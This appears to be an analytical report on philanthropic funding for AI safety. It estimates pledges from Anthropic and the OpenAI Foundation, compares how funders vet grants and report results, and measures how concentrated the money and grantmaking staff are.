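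The OpenAI Foundation's grantmaking has grown very fast. *OpenAI基金会资助两百多个组织，具体都投了啥项目？* (理财随手记, 2026), an AI-generated article, reports that it made about $41 million in grants in 2025 and approved $1 billion in the first eight months of 2026, of which it had paid several hundred million. Nearly all the 2025 money went to 208 American community nonprofits. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) announced another $50 million for 163 such groups, for work such as local journalism and help with public services. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes more than $125 million for scientific datasets.

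The OpenAI Foundation places AI safety under a programme called AI resilience, one of its three initial priorities. It describes its purpose as "maximizing AI's benefits and minimizing its risks", which could cover much more than safety research. The foundation's original plan compared the work to the cybersecurity industry that grew up around the internet. The only known sum is still the $130 million or more in grants to unnamed recipients, so there is little public evidence for Manifund's forecast of $250 million for AI safety in 2026.

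### How much of this money is for AI safety?

The table values Anthropic's shares at the listing price of $83, with *TechCrunch*'s estimates for staff and the match reduced to fit.

| Source | Pledged or set aside | Irrevocably given | Granted so far | For AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | $112B | Only gifts already made, total unknown | No known total | Undecided |
| Anthropic's staff | $20B | Shares already in charities or donor-advised funds, total unknown | No known total | No fixed share |
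| Anthropic's match | $46B | Matches already paid, total unknown | No known total | No fixed share |
| Public Benefit Fund | $70B | None | None announced | No fixed share |
| OpenAI Foundation | Stake of about $130B | The whole stake belongs to the nonprofit | About $1B approved in January–August 2026 | $250M forecast for 2026 |

The four Anthropic rows add up to $248 billion, about 134 times what Manifund's figures imply for all AI safety giving in 2026. But nobody has promised any of it to AI safety. If the donors spent 5% a year and gave a tenth of that to AI safety, the field would receive $1.24 billion a year, about two thirds of the 2026 total. Without the founders' money, it would receive $680 million a year, or $340 million if the share price also halved.

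Anthropic's existing gifts suggest that causes other than AI safety will get a lot of money. The company has promised $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that helps nonprofits use AI, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco. It keeps its safety research in-house because that research also has commercial value. Its clearest recent outside spending on AI safeguards is the $40 million for Public First Action, which is political rather than charitable spending.

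The founders may have similarly broad interests. Dario Amodei has written about the danger of extreme inequality, and Pollard reports that at least one founder plans to donate to a savings programme for American children. Global poverty and animal welfare charities are also preparing for gifts from Anthropic's staff.

### Will money stop being scarce?

Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. Five percent of that would equal all the funding the AI safety field expects in 2026, $1.85 billion. Stan wrote in September that the next wave of AI safety funding depended on the companies listing their shares. The historian Benjamin Soskis thinks these donors will act more urgently than earlier industrialists did, because they see both great danger and great promise in AI. He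 also notes that few technology executives have managed to give away everything they promised.

The money will do little good without people who can judge where to send it. In early 2026, only about 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluated AI safety grants. If the field received another $1.24 billion a year, 60 evaluators would each have to place an extra $21 million annually. Larger grants would help, but they work best for established groups and could leave out the unusual projects that independent donors are well placed to support. Longview and other advisers are already competing for the new donors. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects his organisation to grow but not to dominate.

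Charities make this harder when they all approach the same few donors. *how not to fundraise from anthropic staff* describes a WhatsApp group in which someone asked for projects to pass on to Anthropic employees. Members immediately sent their own projects, many of which did not fit the request. The author advises charities to stop sending unsolicited emails and become "legibly excellent", meaning a busy outsider can quickly see how good they are. This advice is sensible, but it favours groups with measurable results over those doing confidential or speculative work. *incoming money integrity and collective action problems* warns of a worse outcome, in which charities mislead donors to win their money and damage the trust that lets grantees speak frankly to funders.

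The value of these donations depends on share prices, which is another reason for caution. Between 19 and 23 November, the estimated value of the staff pledges, the match and the Public Benefit Fund fell from $156 billion to $144 billion. The $12 billion loss was more than six times what the whole field expects to receive in 2026. Donors can reduce the risk by selling their shares soon after the lock-up ends, and charities can reduce it by hiring only when money has arrived. People who left their jobs because of FTX's promises were harmed by relying on it. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too much on any one funder.

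### Can watchdogs take this money?

A group that tests Anthropic's models may hesitate to publish bad results if its donors own Anthropic shares, even without any threat from them. Its director knows that a fall in the share price would hurt the donors, and that they can give to someone else next year.

Donors' beliefs could change the field even if every grantee speaks freely. People who chose to work at Anthropic probably think, on average, that a careful company can build advanced AI safely, so they may prefer to fund technical research rather than campaigns against building it. If their donations let a research laboratory grow from 10 people to 100 while a campaign group stays at five, the field will look more favourable to Anthropic's strategy even though nobody has changed their mind.

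The hundreds of employees behind the new money share an employer and a source of wealth, so their differences of opinion protect grantees less than you would expect from the number of donors. Supporters of the new money can reply that these employees will still disagree with each other more than one foundation's staff do, and that some may fund criticism of their own employer. Many also understand the technology better than most grantmakers.

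Existing money has this problem too. Redwood Research, which investigated OpenAI's agents, depends on money from Moskovitz and Tuna. Like Tallinn, they invested early in Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor. According to Pollard, a spokesperson said that the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so they would not profit personally. This removes the private gain, but the nonprofit still has less to give if Anthropic's shares fall.

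The strictest safeguard is to refuse the money, as Longview and the Future of Life Institute do with gifts from Anthropic itself. But their rules do not necessarily cover its ordinary employees, and a group that refused all wealth connected to AI would have few large donors left. Donors can also weaken the connection themselves:

- They can sell their shares before making grants, so that the money no longer depends on the company's success.
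- They can give through an independent fund that chooses the grantees and doesn't tell them whose money they receive.
- They can pay for several years at once, so that a critical report does not put next year's salaries at risk.
- The founders can turn their pledge into a binding one, so that they cannot withdraw it if they dislike what the money supports.

How strict a grantee should be about its funding sources depends on its work. A charity that teaches beginners can accept shares from Anthropic staff with little risk. An organisation that tests the company's models, or campaigns for laws that would restrict them, should get most of its income from people with no stake in the result, even if that means staying smaller. Small donors are useful because 2,000 people giving $500 each provide $1 million, and none of them alone can punish the organisation for what it publishes.

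## How the funders check grants and report results

Donors who let a fund choose their grants need to know which funds choose well. Funders publish a lot about where their money goes but much less about what it achieves. The table compares Coefficient Giving with nine of the smaller funders.

| Funder | Checks before a grant | Published about grants | Published about outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Investigator's written case, including risks; conflict rules; legal and sanctions checks | Names, sums and purpose of most grants | Selected successes |
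| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Several recommenders, who declare conflicts; charity status or a sponsor | Names, sums and purpose; reasons only if a recommender shares them | Nothing in its grant announcements |
| Long-Term Future Fund (closed) | Managers' scores, including possible harm; legal review by its parent charity | Most names and sums, some reasons, a few anonymised rejections | A few cases in payout reports |
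| Transformative AI Fund | Staff review; legal review by the same charity | Promises most names and sums, with sample reasons each quarter | Promises an overall assessment |
| Longview Philanthropy | Outside experts; written case against the grant; governance and legal checks | Little about private clients' grants | Forecasts stay private |
| Founders Pledge | Staff research | Names, sums and reasons for its AI grants | Some grantees' earlier results |
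| Schmidt Sciences | Staff and outside scientific reviewers | Names and projects | Researchers' own papers |
| Future of Life Institute | First vetting, then a fuller investigation before the contract | Grant programmes and yearly totals | Nothing in its accounts |
| Manifund | One regrantor's judgement, open to public comment | Proposals, names, sums and most reasons | Little after the grant |
| Lightcone Commons | Evaluators' rankings; optional checks on direct grants | Each funder decides | Too new |

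Legal checks are the most uniform part of the process. In April 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund called its choices "recommendations" because the Centre for Effective Altruism still had to carry out due diligence on them. A similar review applied after the 2025 merger, according to *EA Funds and CEA are merging*.

Conflicts of interest are harder to deal with because the field is small and many evaluators know the applicants. Lightcone Commons, a platform started by Habryka, waived up to $140,000 in fees on the Long-Term Future Fund's last grants because he was also one of the fund's managers. A commenter on *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds* welcomed the waiver but was more concerned that the money could still go to the managers' friends and former colleagues.

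The Survival and Flourishing Fund named nine of its twelve recommenders in 2025, but reported amounts only by track. It lists the purpose of its grants as "general support". This lets grantees change their plans freely, but gives later reviewers no stated goal to judge them against.

### The offer to Nya Dagbladet's foundation

In 2022 the Future of Life Institute offered $100,000 to a foundation linked to Nya Dagbladet, a far-right Swedish online newspaper. The institute never paid the money, but it had put its intention in writing before it understood what the newspaper stood for.

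The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023) describes a seven-step process. The institute receives a proposal, vets it, provisionally decides to fund it and tells the applicant. It investigates the applicant further only after that, then offers a binding contract and pays.

The foundation's proposal for a media project reached the fourth step in August 2022. The institute then believed the newspaper was right of centre and critical of the establishment, and liked its opposition to stationing nuclear weapons in Sweden. In November, during the fifth step, the institute found that the newspaper endorsed "ethnopluralism", a far-right doctrine that ethnic groups should live apart, and rejected the proposal. A Swedish website asked about the grant on 15 December and published an article in January.

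The institute and its critics later disagreed about how firm the offer had been. The institute called its letter a non-binding statement of intent and denied issuing the grant agreement that VICE World News said the institute had revoked. But in the letter, as critics quoted it on the EA Forum, the institute said it had approved the grant and intended to transfer the money promptly once the foundation had registered. The letter mentioned no further investigation, so the foundation had good reason to expect the money.

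Max Tegmark, the institute's president, has a brother who had written for the newspaper. According to the institute, the brother wrote unpaid, the proposal included no money for him, and the revelations shocked him. A family connection is a good reason to ask someone independent to review a proposal, even without a financial interest, as Coefficient Giving does with some conflicts.

The institute said it would do more internal review and, in some cases, seek outside review. It also said it would ask unfamiliar organisations for more information about their staff and history before moving to later steps. This deals with the main fault. The fuller investigation worked, but the institute did it only after promising the grant. Calling a Swedish group that monitors extremism would have been a small effort compared with the damage to the institute's reputation.

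### A review of 28 early grants

Careful checks can prevent an embarrassing grant, but they don't show whether the other grants did any good. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) tried to assess this for 28 grants that were at least two years old. The fund had published its reasons for making these grants. For example, EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) explains $875,150 in grants to 21 grantees.

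Sempere searched briefly online for each grantee and asked few people for information. He judged whether the grantee had achieved the original purpose, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed. He left out five grants worth $195,000 because of conflicts of interest.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
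| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%), accounting for 41% of the money, did at least as well as expected. If all six grants that Sempere could not judge had succeeded, the success rate would be 74%. At first he was inclined to treat a lack of information as failure, but he followed up and learned that some of these grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

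Sempere published only two of his assessments, because a mistaken verdict could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. One was of Robert Miles, who received $39,000 for his videos about AI. His average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, at roughly 7 to 30 cents per view. Sempere rated this more successful than expected, but he could not tell whether the videos had led anyone to become a researcher or donor. The other was of a community centre in Moscow that had received $50,000. He rated it as successful as expected, relying largely on the organiser's own account.

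Grantees who had already done similar work tended to do better. The overall success rate is hard to interpret. Sempere found it intuitively disappointing, while one reader thought it was so high that the fund must be taking too few risks.

### The video game that never appeared

In July 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund approved $100,000 for Lone Pine Games to make a video game about the difficulty of building an AI that lets people switch it off. Almost two years later, *Review of Past Grants* (Nicolae, 2024) found no sign of the game and called for a thorough evaluation of the fund's past grants.

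The manager who had evaluated the application replied that most early projects fail, that money had been unusually plentiful at the time, and that he would probably not make the grant again. This defence would be fair if the game had been finished and nobody played it, but it is weaker when the game doesn't exist. As another commenter argued, nobody can predict whether a game will be popular, but a developer should usually be able to produce one.

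The fund had not paid in stages. Another manager said agreeing on conditions for each payment could double the time it took to evaluate an application. Grantees sent progress reports every six months. The fund could sometimes demand money back, but the manager was reluctant to do that unless someone had spent it on something else. He believed Lone Pine had put in the promised hours. The fund had commissioned some reviews of its past grants but was unhappy with the results.

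A game's value can be hard to judge even after it is finished. *Universal Paperclips*, a game about an AI that makes paperclips, had more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days. One of the fund's managers knew of nobody who had started working on AI safety because of it. A colleague had met several people who learned about safety from it, and guessed that it would have been worth over $100,000.

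### Counting new researchers

One result of training programmes, the number of people who enter the field, is easier to count. AI Safety Camp, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund supports, brings newcomers together for research projects lasting a few weeks. Its organisers paid Arb Research, a consultancy, to assess it.

Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, traced 101 people from three camps. Afterwards, 21 of them published work on AI or AI safety for the first time, not counting their camp projects. Holton and Yagudin excluded those who already had research experience in AI or related fields, which left eight people, about 8% of the 101, whose careers the camp had plausibly changed.

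A survey gave less certain results. Four of the 24 people who replied, or 17%, said the camp had been pivotal to their careers. If it changed no one else's career, the share among all 249 participants would be 1.6%. Holton and Yagudin estimated the true share at 5–10%. At that rate, with 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000, each new researcher would cost between $6,000 and $60,000.

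Two of Arb's directors, including Yagudin, had attended the camp, which is a reason for some caution, though Holton led the work independently. The study also did not measure the quality of the new researchers' work, so a funder cannot use it to judge whether the low cost was good value.

MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024 and received 72 replies, from 46% of the people in its first four programmes. Alumni who had left the field may have been less likely to answer. MATS reports that 78% of respondents had a publication that "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. "Possibly" could mean a 10% chance, so the effect may be much smaller than the figure suggests.

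Neither study had a comparison group. A funder that scores applications could create one by following applicants who scored just above and just below its funding threshold. The two groups should be similar at the start, so differences in their later careers would be better evidence of what the grants changed.

### When one grant in twenty matters

EA Funds expects most of the Transformative AI Fund's grants to achieve little or nothing, and a few large successes to justify the rest. If that is right, a funder can easily choose its grants well and still have a poor record because none of them was a large success.

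Suppose one grant in 20 is a major success, and these successes produce nearly all the value. A funder that has made 20 such grants has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of having had no major success. Suppose a second funder has worse judgement, and only one in 40 of its grants is a major success. After 20 grants each, the better funder has more successes 47% of the time, the worse one has more 18% of the time, and they tie 35% of the time. A donor who chose the funder with more successes would often face a tie or choose the worse funder.

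A review as small as Sempere's has the same problem. If one grant in 20 is a major success, there is a 31% chance that a set of 23 grants includes none. A single grant could also account for almost all the value in his table, but his categories don't distinguish a grant that slightly exceeded expectations from one that transformed the field.

A funder with 20 grants can reasonably say that major successes are too rare to measure its results by, but a funder with hundreds cannot. Among the Long-Term Future Fund's 820 grants, a success rate of one in 20 would mean about 41 major successes, and a rate of one in 40 would mean about 20. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap. Recognising the successes would be harder and can take years.

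### Rating the funds instead of the grants

To help donors, Giving What We Can has examined how funds make decisions. In 2023 it spent about ten researcher-days, including planning and discussion, on each organisation it evaluated. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*, found that Longview consulted well-qualified experts and seriously considered the arguments against its grants. But Longview checked its forecasts only when it renewed a grant. Townsend checked the forecasts for one older grant and found that the grantee had met or exceeded them.

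His evidence was limited because he saw only one case in which Longview had thoroughly investigated a project and then not funded it. Giving What We Can also had a conflict of interest because it had started the fund and written its public reports, though it gave up this work partway through the evaluation. Townsend acknowledged that those reports had left out the possible downsides that Longview discussed internally.

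Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* reported that the Long-Term Future Fund's managers recorded too little of their reasoning and answered applicants slowly. Giving What We Can still recommended both the Long-Term Future Fund and the other fund it compared, and split its own fund's money equally between them because it could not justify preferring either.

Both funds have since stopped taking donations. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements in 2026, but only Longview's fund for nuclear weapons policy was ready for evaluation. Giving What We Can expects to evaluate the Transformative AI Fund in early 2027. Until then, donors have no up-to-date rating from it for a fund that specialises in AI safety.

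### How much should a small fund spend on evaluation?

The main argument for spending little on checking grants is that the grants are small. A Long-Term Future Fund manager put the fund's average grant at about $40,000, compared with more than $5 million at GiveWell. Months of research make sense for a $5 million grant but could cost more than a $40,000 grant itself. Time spent checking old grants also leaves less time for new applicants, who were already waiting too long.

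Donors who cannot see results may give elsewhere. In *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, a donor complained that funds were in effect saying "just trust us". The lack of independent evaluation was one reason the donor had not moved money to projects meant to improve the long-term future.

A commenter on Nicolae's post suggested spending 2% of a fund's money on an outside review. For a fund that gives $1 million a year, that would be $60,000 every three years, or one and a half average grants out of the 75 or so it would make in that time. The review would be worth the money if it made the next three years' grants about 2% better, which seems achievable if the managers act on what they learn.

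The money would go furthest if the fund evaluated only some grants in depth. Two percent of BlueDot's average rapid grant of about $3,200 is only $64, enough to check that the project took place. A reviewer could study a random sample and the largest grants more closely. The fund should also identify its riskiest bets in advance, so that it cannot later blame every failure on risk.

Such records would be especially useful to anyone buying impact certificates and to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where no recommender is assigned to follow a grantee from year to year.

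## How much the funders differ and how far they reduce dependence on one donor

The number of donors, the number of people choosing grants and the range of their views can each grow without the others. AI safety could gain many new donors while the same few people still choose the grants, or gain new grantmakers who all want to fund the same work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round spent only Tallinn's money but had twelve recommenders, who often disagreed. Longview has many clients, but one small staff advises them all. An organisation that fears losing its income needs a second donor, but more donors won't help a researcher whose idea every grantmaker considers hopeless unless they bring in someone who sees the problem differently.

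### Six theories of impact

A funder's theory of impact is its explanation of how its grants make AI safer. Some theories are easy to see in the grants. For example, Schmidt Sciences gave $500,000 to three academics at Ohio State University for AI safety research, according to Ohio State's *Event Recap*. The table lists each funder under the approach it most clearly emphasizes, although most support more than one.

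| Theory of impact | How grants should help | Funders that stress it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict AI | Laws and public pressure slow dangerous development | Tallinn, Future of Life Institute | $1.6M for MIRI |
| Solve technical problems | Researchers learn to control models before these become more capable | Coefficient Giving | $160M for Resolution |
| Build an academic science | Professors develop methods and train students | Schmidt Sciences | $500,000 for the Ohio State academics |
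| Hold companies accountable | Journalists and civil groups expose harm and win better rules | Humanity AI | $2M for the AI Now Institute |
| Back talented people | Small early grants help newcomers start careers and projects | Transformative AI Fund, BlueDot Impact | $63,000 on average for a career change |
| Protect digital minds | Research shows whether AI systems can suffer and how to treat them | Longview, Macroscopic | Fellowships of up to $150,000 a year |

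Some of these grants would be ineligible at another funder. Schmidt Sciences excludes research that promotes a particular law, so it could not pay MIRI to argue for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Humanity AI's open call excludes research-only projects, which make up much of what Schmidt Sciences supports. EA Funds says the Transformative AI Fund does not currently support biosecurity beyond its overlap with AI, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.5 million in 2025 for SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA.

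Tallinn's fund also has limits. According to *SFF is very suboptimal*, the fund recently tried out eligibility rules meant to exclude a large share of "advocacy" projects. *SFF is very suboptimal* describes the rules as confusing and a waste of evaluators' time. They also seem inconsistent with Tallinn's wish to create public demand for regulation.

Lightcone Infrastructure's funding reflects these differences. Coefficient Giving gave it $4.5 million in 2022 and $3 million in 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support*, and later stopped supporting it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.3 million for it in 2025.

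The funders still have more in common than the table shows. Apart from Schmidt Sciences and Humanity AI, most of them took up AI because their founders or staff feared an existential catastrophe, and many of those people know each other through effective altruism. So they may overlook the same ideas even when they disagree about whether to campaign for a pause.

### What Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024

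In 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from several areas that made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking, and decided not to enter new causes by default. It did not publish a full list with the announcement, but people in the affected fields said the areas included research on the moral status of AI systems and work on the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp. Good Ventures also ended support for parts of the rationalist community around LessWrong.

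Moskovitz said he was short of attention, energy and political influence, not money. He had to defend each unusual grant and wanted other donors to share that work. Habryka, whose organisation had lost its funding, objected that after the change, a group that did one thing Good Ventures disliked could lose support for everything else it did.

Habryka had an interest in the outcome, but his objection explains why a 5% cut can matter more than its size suggests. Suppose a policy institute receives $2 million a year from a large donor and fears losing all of it if it also studies whether AI systems can suffer. It will probably drop the study, even if someone else offers to cover its $50,000 cost. The institute would feel free to go ahead only if another donor could replace the $2 million.

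Smaller funders sustained one of the abandoned fields, research on digital minds. Macroscopic already supported this research, and Longview opened a fund for it in 2025. By October 2025 Good Ventures was willing to consider such grants again, along with a wider range of AI policy work from the political right. By then, Coefficient Giving had concluded that relying so heavily on one donor was a structural risk for the fields it supports.

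### How concentrated the money is

The "effective number" of funders is a common measure of concentration. It equals one divided by the sum of the squares of each funder's share of the total. If two funders each provide half the money, the effective number is 1 ÷ (0.25 + 0.25) = 2. If one provides 90% and the other 10%, it is 1 ÷ (0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2, which reflects how little of the larger funder's money the smaller one could replace.

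The table applies this to Manifund's list of funders by size and then changes some of the assumptions.

| Figures used | Coefficient Giving's share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, Manifund's estimates | 72% | 1.8 |
| 2025, with Coefficient Giving's own total of $351M | 69% | 2.0 |
| 2026, Manifund's forecasts from the summer | 56% | 2.6 |
| 2026, Manifund's forecasts from November | 54% | 3.0 |
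| 2026, November forecasts without the OpenAI Foundation | 62% | 2.4 |
| 2026, November forecasts plus $100M from Humanity AI | 51% | 3.3 |

On the November figures, the effective number of equal-sized funders rose from fewer than two to about three in one year. About half of that increase comes from the OpenAI Foundation, which has named none of its AI safety grantees and oversees an AI company. Double counting has a smaller effect. Crediting Good Ventures with BlueDot's grants and Moskovitz's $5 million in Lightcone Commons, and Tallinn's fund with his $10 million there, lowers the effective number for 2026 only to 2.9.

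The list leaves out small donors, governments and AI companies' own safety research. It also omits Humanity AI, which Cummings expects to set the pattern for public-interest AI funding until 2030 (*Humanity AI's $500M Coalition Just Made Its First $18M Bet*, 2026).

Funders other than Coefficient Giving gave about $157 million in 2025. They are forecast to give $852 million in 2026, more than the whole field received in 2025. If Coefficient Giving suddenly withdrew, the effects would still be very painful, but the field as a whole would probably survive.

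Smaller funders do less to reduce the largest grantees' dependence on Coefficient Giving, which committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. That is more than Longview, Macroscopic and AISTOF together expect to give all year. Coefficient Giving renewed its support for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, with $68 million over three years, or almost $23 million a year. Schmidt Sciences expects to give less than that to AI safety in 2026. Resolution began with Coefficient Giving as its only funder, and $52 million of its $160 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs.

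Coefficient Giving is encouraging its strongest grantees to grow, partly so that they can make good use of money from new donors later. The grantees will become less dependent on Coefficient Giving if those donors arrive, but otherwise they will have larger payrolls and still only one funder able to cover them.

New donors could also increase funding without increasing the number of people who decide where it goes. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, calls Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic's executives. He expects it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for the new fortunes. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told him that the organisation was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that he had basically no idea how large it would become.

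Moskovitz and Tuna already give this way. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, and works closely with Coefficient Giving. In summer 2026, about 70 of the roughly 109 full-time AI safety staff at the main funders (64%) worked at Coefficient Giving, so grantmaking staff are about as concentrated as the money. The count includes some people who do not evaluate grants and excludes part-time evaluators, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders. Those recommenders bring in more opinions, but the fund still takes its priorities from Tallinn.

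### How many grantees the funders share

Two funders that support the same organisations probably have similar judgement. At least seven grantees received money from both Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. The round's 88 recommendations went to 86 organisations and individuals, since two appear twice. The public Coefficient Giving grants used in this comparison are 25 grants on AI risk from early 2025, which it listed under its old name, Open Philanthropy, and a few announced elsewhere.

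| Grantee | Recommended in the 2025 round | From Coefficient Giving |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's technology and security centre | $1,022,000 | Grants to RAND for research on computer chips |
| FAR.AI | $919,000 | Part of more than $30M from several funders |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $756,000 | $3,437,000 |
| SecureBio | $754,000 | $56,000 for tests of AI models |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | $311,000 | $5,423,000 |
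| MATS | $289,000 | $660,000 |
| Timaeus | $276,000 | $1,557,000 |

These seven are 8% of the round's grantees and received 13% of its money ($4.3 million of $34.3 million). The true overlap is almost certainly larger, because the sample covers only 25 of the 226 AI safety grants that Coefficient Giving's database lists for 2025. Those 25 grants went to 20 recipients, five of which also appear in Tallinn's round. If the same proportions held for all 226 grants, the two funders would share about 45 grantees, or roughly half of those in Tallinn's round. This is only a rough guess because 20 recipients is a small sample, and the number would be lower if many organisations received several grants.

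Matching grantees by name also produces both false matches and missed ones. Another Open Philanthropy list shows $1.5 million for the think tank Rethink Priorities, but that money was for global health work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported the think tank's AI strategy team and another research team, so the two funders were not backing the same AI safety project. The same Open Philanthropy list puts a London centre for AI safety under a heading other than AI risk, so a search by cause would miss it. Both funders gave money to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, but for different projects that it hosted. The dollar figures for Tallinn's round also include matching pledges that some grantees may never collect.

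Other evidence helps to identify grantees that the two funders do not share. Habryka has said that neither MIRI nor Lightcone, which together account for $2.9 million of the 2025 round, can get money from Coefficient Giving. He also said that METR, which was due to receive $548,000, had mostly avoided Coefficient Giving's money because of conflicts of interest. Many other grantees, including the AI Futures Project, which had the round's largest recommendation at $2 million, are absent from a sample of 25 grants, but that is weak evidence that the two funders do not share them.

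Having both Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as funders gives a grantee some protection against losing one of them, though usually not much. For the five grantees with known sums from each, Coefficient Giving gave $11.1 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $2.4 million. The gap is probably wider at FAR.AI. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its main supporters, but the $919,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended is at most 3% of that total.

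A grantee that only Tallinn supports gains more from his fund, because it might not exist otherwise, but it also depends on him. A small funder must choose between spreading its money over organisations that the large funder already supports, which makes each slightly safer, and paying for work that the large funder refuses. The second seems more valuable when the small funder has good reasons to disagree with the refusal, since $900,000 can sustain a small group but would not save a laboratory that lost $20 million.

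### Two cases of displacement

A small donor's effect on a shared grantee depends on how the large donor responds. Suppose a laboratory wants a budget of $5 million, other donors already give $1 million, and a new donor adds $500,000.

| Large donor's rule | New gift | Others give | Large donor gives | Laboratory receives | Large donor's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill whatever gap is left | No | $1.0M | $4.0M | $5.0M | 80% |
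| Fill whatever gap is left | Yes | $1.5M | $3.5M | $5.0M | 70% |
| Give only as much as others do | No | $1.0M | $1.0M | $2.0M | 50% |
| Give only as much as others do | Yes | $1.5M | $1.5M | $3.0M | 50% |

The first rule leads to displacement, so the laboratory gains no money. But the large donor's share falls from 80% to 70%, which makes the laboratory less dependent on that donor. Complete displacement can therefore still serve a donor who wants to make the laboratory more independent.

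Under the second rule, the large donor matches the $500,000 gift and has $500,000 less to spend elsewhere. Suppose each dollar does 3 points of good at the laboratory and 2 at the large donor's next-best project. If the large donor did not react, the gift would do 1.5 million points of good. If the large donor would otherwise have filled the gap, the gift frees $500,000 for the next-best project, which does 1 million points of good. If the large donor matches the gift, the laboratory gains 3 million points and the next-best project loses 1 million, for a net gain of 2 million.

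This assumes that the large donor spends all its money. Coefficient Giving is short of staff time, so money that a small donor frees might sit unused for a while. In that case, a gift that displaced the large donor's money would have no effect until that money was spent. Matching would become more attractive, because the extra $500,000 would otherwise have stayed idle.

Coefficient Giving appears to follow different rules for different grantees. Many top grantees limit how much of their income comes from one source, which works much like matching. But according to *SFF is very suboptimal*, Good Ventures is often happy for flexible donors to skip the organisations it fully funds and support good projects that it cannot. This suggests that Good Ventures would often cover any shortfall at those organisations anyway. A donor can find out which rule applies by asking the grantee whether its largest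 funder would give less next year if someone else gave more.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's matching pledges may not always attract new donors. In 2025 the fund promised the Centre for the Governance of AI 25 cents for each dollar it raised elsewhere, up to $696,000. To receive the full amount, the centre had to raise about $2.8 million by September 2026. Coefficient Giving had given it $3 million in general support in February 2025. If the fund counted a renewal of that grant, a renewal of the same size could have earned the entire pledge without any new donors.

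According to *Lightcone Commons*, Moskovitz will give $10 million through the platform over the first year if the first round goes well. The platform's cost-sharing rule applies to that money but not to Coefficient Giving's own budget, which is many times larger, so a project that gains $1 million on the platform could still receive $1 million less from Coefficient Giving.

### The same people at several funds

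A list of funders can make the field look more varied than it is, because some people help decide grants at several of them.

| Person | Roles |
|---|---|
| Caleb Parikh | Head of the Long-Term Future Fund until it closed; managing director of the AI Risk Mitigation Fund; evaluator at Lightcone Commons; adviser to the Transformative AI Fund |
| Oliver Habryka | Former manager at the Long-Term Future Fund; helped design the Survival and Flourishing Fund's software; runs Lightcone Commons and evaluates grants there |
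| Nate Soares | Recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025; evaluator at Lightcone Commons; president of MIRI |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund several times; evaluator at Lightcone Commons |
| Lowe Lundin | Former head of AI grantmaking at Astralis; head of the Transformative AI Fund; adviser on the Long-Term Future Fund's last grants |

Four of these five were among the seven evaluators that Lightcone Commons had confirmed for its first round. An applicant rejected by both the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund may therefore meet some of the same evaluators on the new platform. Another of the seven, Yafah Edelman, is chief strategy officer at Epoch AI, one of Coefficient Giving's largest grantees.

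Funders have sometimes tried to avoid sharing staff. When Bergal stepped down from the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023, Parikh announced, under the name calebp, that the chair of a second fund at EA Funds, who also worked for Coefficient Giving, planned to step down too. Three years later, the Long-Term Future Fund's managers kept control of most of its remaining money because they believed that donors had trusted them in particular. That is fair to the donors, but it means that closing the fund did little to change who chose the grants.

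Staff also move between the largest funders. Jacob Trefethen left Coefficient Giving to lead the OpenAI Foundation's work on AI for preventing and treating disease. Berger told Smith that the two organisations have chosen several of the same areas, including AI resilience, and try to share notes. Shared experience can prevent mistakes, and grantmakers with any experience of AI safety are scarce. But a new funder that hires from an old one will probably start with many of the same contacts and assumptions.

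### Money that passes between funders

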